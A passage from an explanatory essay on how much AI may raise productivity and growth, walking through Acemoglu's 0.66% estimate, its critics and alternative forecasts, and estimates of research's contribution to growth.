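The most familiar obstacle is that ideas may keep getting harder to find. How much AI would help depends on why. One possible reason is the burden of knowledge: each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything new. AI might largely remove this burden, since it can absorb far more of the literature than a person can. The other possible reason is that researchers have already made the easier discoveries, as when people fish out a pond. AI would be a better fisherman, but in their words "it wouldn't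 change what is in the pond". An economy-wide estimate of β combines both effects, so β might be lower for AI than for human researchers, but the evidence available at the time didn't show how much lower.

Physical limits on essential processes are another possible bottleneck. Computers have become vastly faster, but power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits further gains. Similarly, the intelligence of a self-improving AI might grow explosively, but output would too only if physical tasks were inessential, or if greater intelligence could keep raising productivity at those tasks without limit. Aghion and colleagues describe Moore's law as a possible cautionary tale, because economic growth did not accelerate as computers became faster.

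Automation could also weaken firms' incentive to do research. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues model innovation as a step that machines do followed by a step that needs people. As the machine step becomes instantaneous, each new product displaces the last almost at once, so firms earn nothing from the human step and stop paying for it, which slows growth. This result depends on private firms doing the research for profit and may not apply to publicly funded science.

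Aghion and colleagues say that they are speculating in order to shape a research agenda, not making a forecast. They do not estimate the elasticity between research tasks or the speed of automation, and they write that economists know too little to model how automation proceeds. They show that a singularity is compatible with standard growth theory and state the conditions it would require. Of those conditions, β was the only one that economists had measured at all directly. An economy-wide estimate of 3 is evidence against a singularity, but the dispute over how to measure β and the possibility that AI would change it weaken that evidence.

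### Searching among combinations of ideas

The idea production function does not explain where ideas come from. In a 1998 growth model, the economist Martin Weitzman proposed that new ideas are combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get new ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) recounts his example of Thomas Edison's plan for lighting homes, which combined the light bulb with the existing idea of a gas distribution network.

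A set of n ideas has 2^n possible combinations, because each idea is either included or left out. That is about a million combinations for 20 ideas and about a trillion for 40. Nearly all of them are useless, and researchers could never examine more than a tiny fraction. Discovery is therefore limited by how well researchers can predict which combinations are worth trying, and deep learning is good at prediction.

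Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, built this into a growth model. If a researcher can draw on enough ideas to make Z combinations, the number of discoveries is proportional to

(Z^p − 1) / p

where p, between zero and one, reflects how well researchers can search the combinations. As p approaches zero, this becomes the logarithm of Z, which is proportional to the number of ideas the researcher knows. Searching then means little more than changing one element of a known combination at a time, and the model reduces to the usual idea production function. Small increases in p make a large difference:

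| Ideas a researcher can use | Discoveries if p = 0 | Discoveries if p = 0.1 | Discoveries if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 30 | 75 |
| 40 | 28 | 150 | 1,275 |

The units are arbitrary, so only the ratios matter. Doubling the number of ideas doubles discoveries if p is zero, but multiplies them by 5 if p is 0.1 and by 17 if p is 0.2. So better prediction is most useful to researchers who already know a lot or can pool their knowledge in teams.

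AI can also help researchers find existing knowledge, for instance by picking out relevant papers. In the model, the number of ideas that one researcher can use is A^f, with f between zero and one, and long-run growth is proportional to 1/(1−f). Raising f from 0.5 to 0.6 would therefore permanently raise growth by a quarter. This optimistic result comes partly from the range that Agrawal and colleagues allow for f. Unless researchers often duplicate one another's discoveries, that range implies a β below one, which means that ideas get harder to find much more slowly than Bloom and colleagues estimated for the economy.

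Whether better prediction permanently raises growth depends on what happens to p as knowledge accumulates. Agrawal and colleagues assume that p falls towards zero, because the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any search method. AI then speeds up growth for a time and leaves a level effect. If p instead stayed even slightly above zero, growth would eventually rise without bound. They assumed that p falls to zero partly because unbounded growth would make the model break down. That is a reasonable modelling choice, but it is not evidence about AI. The model therefore cannot settle whether a singularity is possible, but it is useful for showing how prediction could make research more productive.

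A later model, in Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, focuses on choosing which costly tests to run first. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 candidate molecules would work and a laboratory can test only 100. If it chose at random, it would find an average of one working molecule in every ten such projects. If an AI system could reliably narrow the list to 1,000 candidates that included all ten, the laboratory would average one per project, a tenfold increase without any test becoming faster or cheaper. A slow task can therefore hold research back less than its speed suggests if AI reduces the number of wasted tests. But the laboratory still has to run the tests, and it gains little where AI lacks good data for its predictions.

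AI may also change which combinations of ideas researchers try. Bazzichi and colleagues model firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations succeed less often but add more to knowledge when they do. AI makes them relatively easier, which should encourage bolder research. But it also helps competitors, so a successful firm has less time to profit before a rival overtakes it. This threat is greatest after a bold innovation, which creates the most opportunities for rivals.

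In Bazzichi and colleagues' main simulation, firms become bolder until AI does about 80% of research tasks, and more cautious after that. Knowledge keeps growing faster throughout, because innovations become more frequent. With other assumptions, boldness peaks when AI does about 25% of the tasks, and growth begins to slow at about 70%. If bold innovations did not create extra opportunities for rivals, more automation would never make firms more cautious. The researchers chose these parameter values for illustration, so the percentages are not predictions.

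Their result about incentives is more robust because it does not depend on those particular values. With the amount of research held fixed, firms choose combinations that are closer together than is best for society whenever a typical innovation raises knowledge by less than about 172%, which must cover almost every real innovation. Firms consider the profits they would lose to rivals, but not what everyone else gains when later researchers build on their work.

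## 2024: Acemoglu estimates a gain below 1% and sets science aside

The models of 2017 to 2019 describe how AI could affect the production of ideas, but they give no dates. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) asked the narrower question of how much AI will add to US productivity over ten years. He used the task model he had developed with Restrepo, but he wrote the article alone, so the estimate and its treatment of science are his own.

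Acemoglu estimated a gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, but much larger forecasts were circulating at the time. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would raise US productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade. The McKinsey Global Institute thought that AI and other automation together could add 1.5 to 3.4 points a year to GDP growth in advanced economies.

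### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication used earlier for a single firm's new machine also works for a whole economy, as the economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978. If AI makes a group of tasks cheaper,

gain in TFP = those tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving

The formula is short because it leaves out what happens next, as firms move workers to other tasks, prices change, and customers buy different things. In a competitive economy, these adjustments hardly affect total output if the initial change is small. Firms have already spread workers across tasks so that one more hour is worth the same everywhere, and moving a few hours between tasks therefore gains almost nothing. It also makes no difference whether AI takes over a task or helps a person do it faster, since both reduce the task's cost.

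Among other conditions, the theorem requires the change to be small, as it is in Acemoglu's estimate. With his inputs, a full calculation gives a gain of 0.67% to 0.72%, depending on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and the shortcut gives 0.66%. The theorem also requires competitive markets. Firms with market power charge more than their costs and produce too little, so if AI shifts business towards or away from them, total output changes in a way the formula misses.

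Finally, there must be no spillovers, meaning that whoever pays for an activity receives all its benefits. Research violates this condition almost by definition, because other people can use an idea without paying for it. Hulten's theorem weights research by what is spent on it, so it understates the gain from a tool that improves research.

### From 20% of tasks to 0.66%

Acemoglu needed to know which tasks AI could do, how many of those would be worth handing to AI, and how much money that would save. He took all three from other people's research.

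Acemoglu based the first on *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They count a task as exposed if AI could technically make the work more efficient, whether or not anyone would use it that way. Acemoglu used their most detailed ratings, in which GPT-4 judged how much of each of about 19,000 tasks could be done by AI, including software that developers might later build on language models. He counted only tasks where it judged that share to be more than half, grouped them by occupation and weighted the occupations by total wages. The result was 20%, which he treated as a share of GDP.

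The second number comes from Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*. They studied computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. For 414 tasks that involve looking at something, they asked people who knew the work how accurate a worker has to be, estimated the cost of a system with that accuracy, and compared it with wages. One of their illustrations is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop and maintain. Across US businesses, only 23% of the wages for vision tasks went to work that a firm could profitably automate. Acemoglu applied this share to all exposed tasks:

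0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6% of GDP

The cost saving is an average of two studies. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang, office professionals with ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40% faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer service staff with an AI assistant worked about 14% faster. Acemoglu used the average, 27%, as the saving in labour costs, without subtracting the price of the AI tools. Labour makes up 53.5% of costs in the industries concerned, so the saving in total costs is

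0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, or 14.4%

and the gain in productivity is

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

That is about 0.07 percentage points a year. If TFP would otherwise grow 1% a year, it would grow 1.07%.

Many writers instead quote 0.71%, the figure in the April 2024 draft. A widely read Marginal Revolution blog post, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), repeated it. The difference seems to come from a change in labour's share, which was 57% in the draft (0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.71%). *Economic Policy* published the final article online in 2024 and in its printed volume for 2025, so some writers cite it as Acemoglu (2025). The print version also gives 0.66%.

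Acemoglu calls 0.66% an upper bound. Fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and firms may need many years to reorganise around a new technology. These are good reasons to expect slow gains from automation and task complementarity, the only two channels his bound covers.

### How well the inputs have held up

Newer estimates of the exposed share differ. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) puts it at 40% of labour income, about twice Acemoglu's figure. Better AI cannot explain the doubling, because the paper uses Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, which are based on models of the GPT-3.5 generation, and a similar cut-off at half of a task. The exposed share evidently depends a good deal on how researchers process the ratings. Adhikari (2026), in the personal blog *AI Economics*, compares Acemoglu's inputs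 with data from Anthropic on how people use its models and finds that both imply a share of 18% to 20% of wages.

The 23% is the weakest input. It covers only computer vision, and Acemoglu concedes that extending it to all AI is "not an innocuous step". He also uses it as a ten-year forecast, although Svanberg and colleagues calculated it at "today's costs" and projected the effect of falling costs separately. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, read those projections as implying that about 50% of exposed tasks would be profitable within ten years if costs fell 22% a year, roughly the recent trend for computing. Acemoglu doubts that the cost of vision systems will fall that fast, since they also need data and engineers, whose costs do not fall with the price of chips. He regards even a 10% annual decline as aggressive, which would raise the share to about 30% and the TFP gain to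 about 0.9%.

Neil Thompson, one of Svanberg's co-authors, said in an article from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that vision tasks would take decades to become economical for firms even if costs fell 20% a year. This is compatible with Aghion and Bunel's 50%, because the remaining half could take much longer.

Thompson's group has since published a lower figure. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) let firms automate part of a task rather than all or none of it, and found that work accounting for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating for individual firms. The share rises sharply if one supplier builds a system and sells it to everybody, because the fixed costs that made the bakery's camera uneconomic are then shared among many customers. Companies already sell language models this way, so a share calculated firm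 by firm, whether 11% or 23%, is probably too low for language models.

The cost savings come from experiments with AI systems of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation. Adhikari compares speed-ups of 1.2 to 1.6 times in such experiments with speed-ups of 9 to 12 times in Anthropic's data. The larger speed-ups are hard to generalise because people tend to use AI for the work it does best. Adhikari attributes a 16-fold gap between the two resulting growth estimates to this difference, but speed cannot account for all of it. In Acemoglu's formula, working ten times as fast saves 90% of labour costs instead of 27%, which raises the TFP gain from 0.66% to 2.2%.

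The following table changes one of Acemoglu's inputs at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Acemoglu's value | Alternative | Source of the alternative | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 40% | Penn Wharton Budget Model | 1.3% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 11% | Li and colleagues | 0.3% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | Aghion and Bunel | 1.4% |
| Labour-cost saving | 27% | 90% | Tenfold speed-up, from Adhikari | 2.2% |

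No single change to Acemoglu's inputs brings his result near the forecasts of Goldman Sachs or McKinsey, but several together would. With 40% of tasks exposed, half of them profitable and a 90% saving, the formula gives 9.6%, or nearly 1% a year. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and these are large enough that the full calculation gives 11% to 14%. Acemoglu's modest result therefore comes from his inputs.

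### Easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because researchers had tested AI on work that suits it. He calls a task easy to learn, however hard people find it, if there is a reliable measure of success and a fairly simple link between action and result. Examples are boiling an egg and writing a standard piece of code, which either runs or crashes.

Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard for an AI system to learn. The answer depends on the patient's history and on many rare conditions, and no large set of records shows which diagnoses were right. The system therefore has to learn from what doctors usually do, with no way to identify the best ones. Acemoglu expects it to perform about as well as the average doctor, which leaves little room for savings.

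To estimate how much exposed work is easy, he and a research assistant sorted tasks by their verbs ("transcribe" is easy, "diagnose" is hard) and by the type of activity. They labelled 500 tasks by hand and trained a statistical model to classify all 4,089 exposed tasks from this information. By wages, 72.6% of exposed work came out as easy. For hard tasks Acemoglu assumed a labour-cost saving of 7%, half the gain in the customer service study, which is 3.7% of total costs. So

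0.033 × 0.144 + 0.013 × 0.037 = 0.0053, or 0.53%

after allowing for rounding. The 7% is a guess, as he makes clear, but not much depends on it. If AI saved nothing at all on hard tasks, the total would still be 0.48%.

The distinction is more interesting for research than the small adjustment suggests. In a footnote, Acemoglu discusses AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape is hard to predict because it depends on many things at once. But scientists can observe the true shape, so a model with enough computing power can learn to predict it better than people do. The same should hold wherever researchers can check an answer reliably, as with a mathematical proof. It does not hold for choosing a good research question or judging another scientist's work, and Acemoglu's team classified "evaluate scholarly work" as a hard activity.

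### From productivity to GDP and welfare

GDP should rise by more than TFP, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more equipment. If the capital stock grows in line with output, and capital earns 43% of income, each 1% of TFP adds about 1.75% to GDP. GDP then rises by 1.16% over ten years, or 0.93% with the adjustment for hard tasks. If AI instead leads to as much investment as earlier automation did, Acemoglu calculates that GDP rises by 1.56%, or 1.40% with the adjustment. People's welfare rises by less than GDP, because they have to consume less to pay for the additional investment.

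Some of the increase in GDP could even be harmful. AI may create new tasks that earn money by manipulating people, such as designing addictive social media or attacking computer systems. To illustrate, Acemoglu used an experiment in which students would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram while their friends did, but would also pay $19 a month to get everyone in their network, themselves included, off the platform. Each $53 of revenue thus goes with a net loss of $19, or 36%. He put the value of comparable activities at 2% of GDP, based on the revenues of social media and digital advertising companies and on spending on cyberattacks and defence. AI could then add 2% to GDP while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72%. (The article also gives this as 0.072% at one point, which is a slip.)

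*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu gives no reason to expect harm from AI to resemble harm from social media, or bad new tasks to outweigh good ones. This seems right, and Acemoglu calls the exercise very speculative. The objection does not affect the 0.66%, which leaves out both good and bad new tasks. He left out the good ones because they are hard to measure and because he thinks the industry is focusing on automation and on making money from personal data. He writes that the gains could be much bigger if companies changed direction.

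### Why the estimate leaves out science

Early in the article, Acemoglu notes that AI could have "revolutionary effects by changing the process of science" and mentions DeepMind's work on proteins and crystals. He sets this possibility aside because such large-scale breakthroughs "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame" and because much of the current debate is about automation and task complementarity.

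The second reason explains his choice of topic and has no bearing on what AI can do for science. The first is a judgement about timing, which he builds into his model as an assumption without citing evidence for it. Output in the model equals a factor B times the combined output of all tasks, and AI that improved "the practice of science and invention" could raise B. He writes that this may happen in future, but he holds B constant for ten years.

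This assumption matters a lot because a 1% rise in B raises TFP by 1%, which is more than AI's entire effect on the 4.6% of the economy that he counts. If better science raised B by 0.07% a year, his estimate would double.

The idea production function suggests that AI might need to improve research only modestly to have a noticeable effect on TFP. Suppose that TFP grows 1% a year, that all of this growth comes from research, and that β is 3. If AI caused a one-time, permanent 10% increase in research productivity, TFP would be about 0.85% higher after ten years and 3.2% higher in the long run. Under Hulten's theorem, the same improvement would raise TFP by only 0.3% if research accounts for 3% of GDP, because the calculation includes the savings on research but not the gains to other people who use the results.

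These figures overstate the gain from AI, because some TFP growth has other sources and discoveries take time to reach production. If the delay were ten years, the gain within Acemoglu's forecast period would be zero. Aghion and Bunel note that productivity gains from electricity took about thirty years to appear, and Acemoglu cites work suggesting that digital technologies may need twenty. His judgement is therefore reasonable for new drugs and materials, which must be tested and manufactured, but less convincing for better software, which firms can adopt within months.

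The 0.66% estimate includes scientists as employees whose reports and data analysis AI might make cheaper, though *GPTs are GPTs* found that jobs relying heavily on science and critical thinking were less exposed than others. The estimate does not include any additional discoveries.

Acemoglu did not estimate the effect of automated innovation, so his figure is not evidence that AI-driven research would do little for growth. Readers can easily miss this when the number appears without its assumptions. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares his "0.71% over 10 years" with scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek in which GDP grows as much as 18% a year, and names the automation of innovation as one of three questions that divide the forecasts. The comparison also sets a ten-year total for productivity against an annual rate for GDP, and it uses the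 figure from Acemoglu's draft.

Readers who miss Agrawal and colleagues' explanation of the contrast they draw between Acemoglu and Jones run a similar risk. Challenger's *Macro Musing*, an investment firm's commentary, is more careful on this point. It says Acemoglu believes AI could fundamentally change research and innovation, and it attributes part of the gap between high and low forecasts to timing.

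### The same formula with a result ten times as large

In June 2024, Aghion and Bunel published an estimated gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, using Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two calculations. The last column here shows how Acemoglu's 0.66% grows as Aghion and Bunel's inputs replace his, from the top down.

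| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks that are profitable | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Labour-cost saving | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel differ most from Acemoglu on exposure, where their case is weakest. Two of the three studies they consider estimate the exposed share in advanced economies at 18.5% and 19.9%, close to Acemoglu's figure. They chose the third, which estimates about 60% for the United States, based on the abilities that jobs require instead of individual tasks. That study does not weight tasks by their share of GDP, so they had to assume that exposed work is spread fairly evenly across sectors. With Acemoglu's 20% and their other inputs, the gain would be 2.3%.

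Aghion and Bunel's other two changes are better justified. Keeping the profitable share at 23% means assuming that AI gets no cheaper in ten years, which they reasonably reject. Their figure for cost savings includes the experiment with programmers, who finished 56% faster with an AI assistant. Acemoglu left it out of his main estimate, which would otherwise have been 0.89%, because the task was narrow and unusually well suited to the tool. They also point out that the gain in customer service grew from 14% in the first month to about 25% after three, and the later figure is surely the better guide to a ten-year effect. The last row reflects only Acemoglu's revision of his draft, since they took their 57% from the earlier version.

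Aghion and Bunel got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by combining the lowest values they found plausible, then the highest. They also tried a method that does not use tasks. Productivity growth would rise by 0.8 points a year if AI had the same effect as computers did in the United States from the mid-1990s, and by 1.3 points if it had the same effect as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s. This method avoids uncertain inputs but assumes that AI belongs in the same class as the most important technologies of the past, and much of the disagreement among forecasters is about that assumption.

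Aghion and Bunel also leave out the production of ideas. They call their estimate a lower bound in this respect, but add that a few dominant technology companies could hold growth back. In their view, cheaper production raises growth only temporarily, whereas AI that generates ideas would raise it permanently. Under the semi-endogenous theory described earlier, growth would stay higher only if the research tools kept improving.

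The tenfold gap between 0.66% and 6.8% thus comes from different views of how much ordinary work AI will make cheaper, and has nothing to do with science. A forecast that included research would have to add another term, which would probably be even less certain.

### Acemoglu's position since 2024

Acemoglu has stood by the estimate. In December 2024, MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gave his forecast as a GDP gain of 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years and a productivity gain of about 0.05% a year, which corresponds to the version with hard tasks. In November 2026, the website of the MIT Stone Center, which he co-directs, still listed his original four inputs and the 0.66% estimate. The centre had added a third set of forecasts, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, whose most modest scenario is close to his. Visitors to the page can also enter their own values, and the centre invites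 researchers to submit new studies because it expects the estimates to change.

His comments on science have changed more than his estimate. In 2024 he treated large advances in science as unlikely before about 2034, but in the 2026 interview with Lichtenberg he acknowledged that AI was already contributing to discovery. The two statements are compatible, because a model can make real discoveries without changing how most scientists work or what firms produce. But the case for leaving science out of a ten-year forecast now depends more on how long discoveries take to affect the economy than on doubts about what AI can discover.

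## 2024 to 2025: Critics object that research was left out, and others ask how much research contributes to growth

Acemoglu set science aside because he did not expect large advances within ten years. His critics reply that even a small, lasting change in research could outweigh everything he counted, because cheaper office work raises output once, while a faster flow of ideas adds to it every year. If better research raised TFP growth from 1% to 1.1% a year, the gain would pass Acemoglu's 0.66% in the seventh year and reach about 5% after fifty. With β at 3, this would take an initial 10% improvement in research tools and then a further 0.3% a year, a modest requirement for a technology that is improving quickly. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because AI could also keep lowering the cost of ordinary work.

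The LessWrong post that criticised Acemoglu's treatment of harmful new tasks also objected that he left out research. It called science probably the most important channel and suggested that heavier use of computing in research could double productivity growth. It gave no calculation, and the models of 2017 to 2019 imply smaller gains. With β at 3, even fully automated research raises growth only from 1% to 1.5%, unless research machines multiply faster than output. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* similarly complains that most economists who study AI ignore the possibility of AI improving itself.

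Agrawal and colleagues, more cautiously, expect modest changes in how science produces knowledge to matter more for long-run growth than changes in how firms produce goods. They would call a rise in growth from 2% to 4% transformational. They also contrast Acemoglu's judgement about timing with the predictions of people who run AI companies, who know the technology well but can raise money more easily by being optimistic.

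### Amodei's "compressed 21st century"

One of them is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026. He defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

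Amodei starts from the claim that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as genome sequencing, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks better researchers could make these discoveries ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill matters more than luck, and many could have been made sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. He does not expect a hundredfold speed-up, because cells take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

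The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because its importance is obvious only in hindsight. Biologists in the 1980s had many other curiosities to pursue, and most presumably produced nothing important. A cleverer researcher would have saved the 25 years only by recognizing that CRISPR was the one worth pursuing.

Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about inventions, because laws, habits and corruption hold growth back, and he did not forecast productivity. He describes growth of 20% a year in poor countries as a "dream scenario". Most of the benefits he lists are longer and healthier lives, which GDP hardly measures. His prediction contradicts Acemoglu's view of what science will achieve in ten years, but it could come true without much change in measured TFP.

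### What a 30% cut in the cost of research is worth

Research and development (R&D) makes up about 3% of US GDP. If AI cut its cost by 30%, Hulten's theorem would give a one-time gain in productivity of

0.03 × 0.30 = 0.009, or 0.9%

This is more than Acemoglu's whole estimate, but it relies on the strong assumption that the 30% applies to all research costs, including laboratories and clinical trials.

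The 0.9% is the value of the people and equipment that research no longer needs. It is the right figure if companies and governments do the same research as before and spend the savings elsewhere. If they keep spending 3% of GDP on research, they get 43% more of it (1/0.7 = 1.43). Without spillovers to other firms, another dollar of research is worth about a dollar, so 0.9% is still roughly correct. If other firms can use the results, that dollar of research is worth more than a dollar, and the theorem does not count the extra value.

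If research produces all TFP growth, as in the earlier examples, 43% more research eventually raises TFP by about 13%, fourteen times the figure from Hulten's theorem. The gain after ten years is 3.6% if every discovery raises productivity immediately.

### How much growth comes from research

Research plays a modest role in official growth statistics. These statistics divide growth in output per hour into contributions from more capital per hour, a more skilled workforce, and TFP, and R&D appears in two of the three. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* explains that one measure covers the value of R&D to whoever paid for it, and another covers the spillovers from privately funded R&D to other firms. The total effect includes both.

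The part of R&D's benefit that goes to its owners counts as capital, and it contributed 0.1 percentage points of the 2.0% annual growth in labour productivity between 1987 and 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity growth and the contributions of capital intensity, labor composition*. The spillovers count as TFP, and the bureau estimates that they contributed about 0.2 points a year. Together, owned R&D and spillovers from privately funded R&D explain around 15% of labour productivity growth.

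Nobody can observe spillovers directly, however. In earlier versions of its calculation, the bureau assumed that private R&D earned a 30% rate of return and public R&D 10%. A higher assumed return would have raised research's estimated contribution to growth.

Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University (not the Charles Jones of the growth models) and Lawrence Summers of Harvard worked in the opposite direction. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagined that the United States stopped all research for one year and then resumed exactly where it had left off. The country would save a year's research spending, which has averaged about 2.7% of GDP. But it would reach every later level of income a year late, and since income per person grows 1.8% a year, people would be about 1.8% poorer in every future year. With future income discounted at 5% a year,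 the benefit of each dollar of research is

(0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 = 13.3 dollars

The social rate of return, which includes benefits to everyone and not just to the firm that paid, is 0.018/0.027, or 67% a year.

This method includes failed projects, duplicated work and spillovers between distant industries without anyone having to trace them. But it relies on the very strong assumption that income per person would stop growing if R&D stopped.

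The two approaches differ mainly in what they assume. Research's contribution to growth roughly equals its rate of return times the share of output invested in it. Growth accountants assume a return and calculate the contribution, getting a few tenths of a percentage point. Jones and Summers assume that the contribution is the full 1.8 points and calculate the return. Growth accounting also credits capital with the growth that comes from more capital per worker. Jones and Summers credit that growth to research, because in standard theory firms would eventually stop adding capital per worker if technology stood still.

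Jones and Summers tested how much their result would fall under less favourable assumptions. The last row of this table applies their formula to another case, in which research causes only half of growth.

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar of R&D | Social rate of return |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | $13.3 | 67% |
| Benefits arrive after 6.5 years | $9.6 | 20% |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.9 | 11% |
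| Capital earns a third of the credit | $8.9 | 44% |
| Ideas are useful only when built into new capital | $4.0 | 20% |
| Research causes half of growth | $6.7 | 33% |

A dollar of R&D would still return about $3.20 if several of these corrections applied at once, with a 6.5-year delay, a third of the credit going to capital, and research causing half of the rest. The figure would be higher if it included the benefits of American research to other countries and the value of better health, much of which GDP misses. But these returns are all averages, and the projects AI adds to existing research may be worth less than the average one.

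Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, estimated both the return on government research and its contribution to growth, rather than assuming either. They searched the postwar budgets of five federal agencies for large changes in research funding that were mostly unexpected and had little to do with the state of the economy, then followed TFP for up to 15 years after each change. When civilian funding rose enough to increase the government's stock of R&D by 1%, TFP eventually rose by about 0.2%. Part of that rise came from new schools, roads and other public works that followed the research money. After removing this part, they estimated a return of 140% to 210% and attributed at least a fifth of postwar TFP growth to civilian government research. They found no reliable effect of defence research on TFP.

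In *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens argue that these much higher returns are compatible with the 67% figure. Government does more of the basic research that others can build on, and a 2013 study by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated a social return of 55% for private R&D. If defence research earns much less than civilian research, the average could easily be near 67%. Still, the largest share of the additional civilian money went to NASA, so the estimate depends heavily on the space programme, and other research may not have similar spillovers.

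If private spillovers account for about a quarter of TFP growth and civilian government research for a fifth, research explains a little under half. This seems a more reasonable starting point than either 15% of labour productivity growth or all of it, although the two estimates come from methods that were not designed to be combined.

### Erdil and Barnett's case for broad automation

In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, used figures like these to argue that enthusiasts were wrong to expect AI to raise growth mainly through R&D. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they accept that an AI system able to do all R&D, and used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to growth, but argue that the same system would add more by doing the work of people outside R&D.

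They begin with the bureau's 0.2 points a year for private R&D and add about as much for public R&D. The public figure rests on an earlier estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens that government research accounted for a quarter of TFP growth, which they later revised to a fifth. On these figures, R&D accounts for half of TFP growth of 0.8% a year, but only about 20% of labour productivity growth of 1.9%. Additional capital accounts for about half of labour productivity growth. Spending on capital investment is also higher, at about $5 trillion a year, compared with $1 trillion for private R&D.

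They estimate that a 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. They concede that the effect of R&D is larger if research drives all TFP growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume. But 1% more R&D then raises output by about 0.3% (close to 1/β), still half the effect of labour. They also argue that because most of the benefits of research go to other firms, AI companies will earn more by selling systems that do ordinary jobs than systems that do research.

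Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate science first. They went through 14 tasks of medical scientists in the O*NET database and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them, including only one of the five most important. The other tasks involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing long studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already have taken over a large share of ordinary jobs.

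Their figure of 20% probably understates research's role, because it leaves out the investment that higher TFP leads to. If capital earns a third of income, including that investment raises research's contribution from 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, or just under a third of labour productivity growth.

The comparison of labour with R&D has a more serious weakness, because it compares equal percentage increases in quantities of very different sizes. By Erdil and Barnett's figures, the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. A 1% increase in all labour therefore takes about 20 times as many AI workers as a 1% increase in research labour, but raises output only five times as much. Each additional AI worker would be worth up to four times as much in research, though the true ratio is lower because researchers also need equipment. While AI workers are scarce,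 society gains more by putting them into research. Once there are enough of them to do most jobs, Erdil and Barnett are right that the rest of the economy offers the larger total gain.

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, focuses on which jobs AI will take first. Its author expects AI research to be automated early. AI researchers are expensive, so replacing them saves a lot even if the systems are costly to run. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because a few excellent ideas can make up for many bad ones. Few regulations require a person to do the work, and AI companies understand it better than any other job. The author adds that faster research in chips or weapons could matter more to governments than its share of GDP suggests. A commenter objects that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than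 it would add to GDP.

AI also does not have to do a scientist's whole job to speed up science. Amodei imagines AI systems that design experiments and tell people which ones to run, as the head of a laboratory does with graduate students. A medical scientist would still handle the toxic materials. Erdil and Barnett answer that software and laboratory equipment have already automated parts of research without dramatic acceleration, which suggests that the remaining parts hold research back. Their evidence on AI coding tools dates from early 2025, when those tools were much weaker.

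The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the order in which AI will take over work, and about how much it can speed up research that still depends on people. Neither side supports Acemoglu's estimate. Erdil and Barnett think broad automation could eventually make the economy grow ten times as fast as today, so they think he greatly underestimated what AI will do in ordinary jobs.

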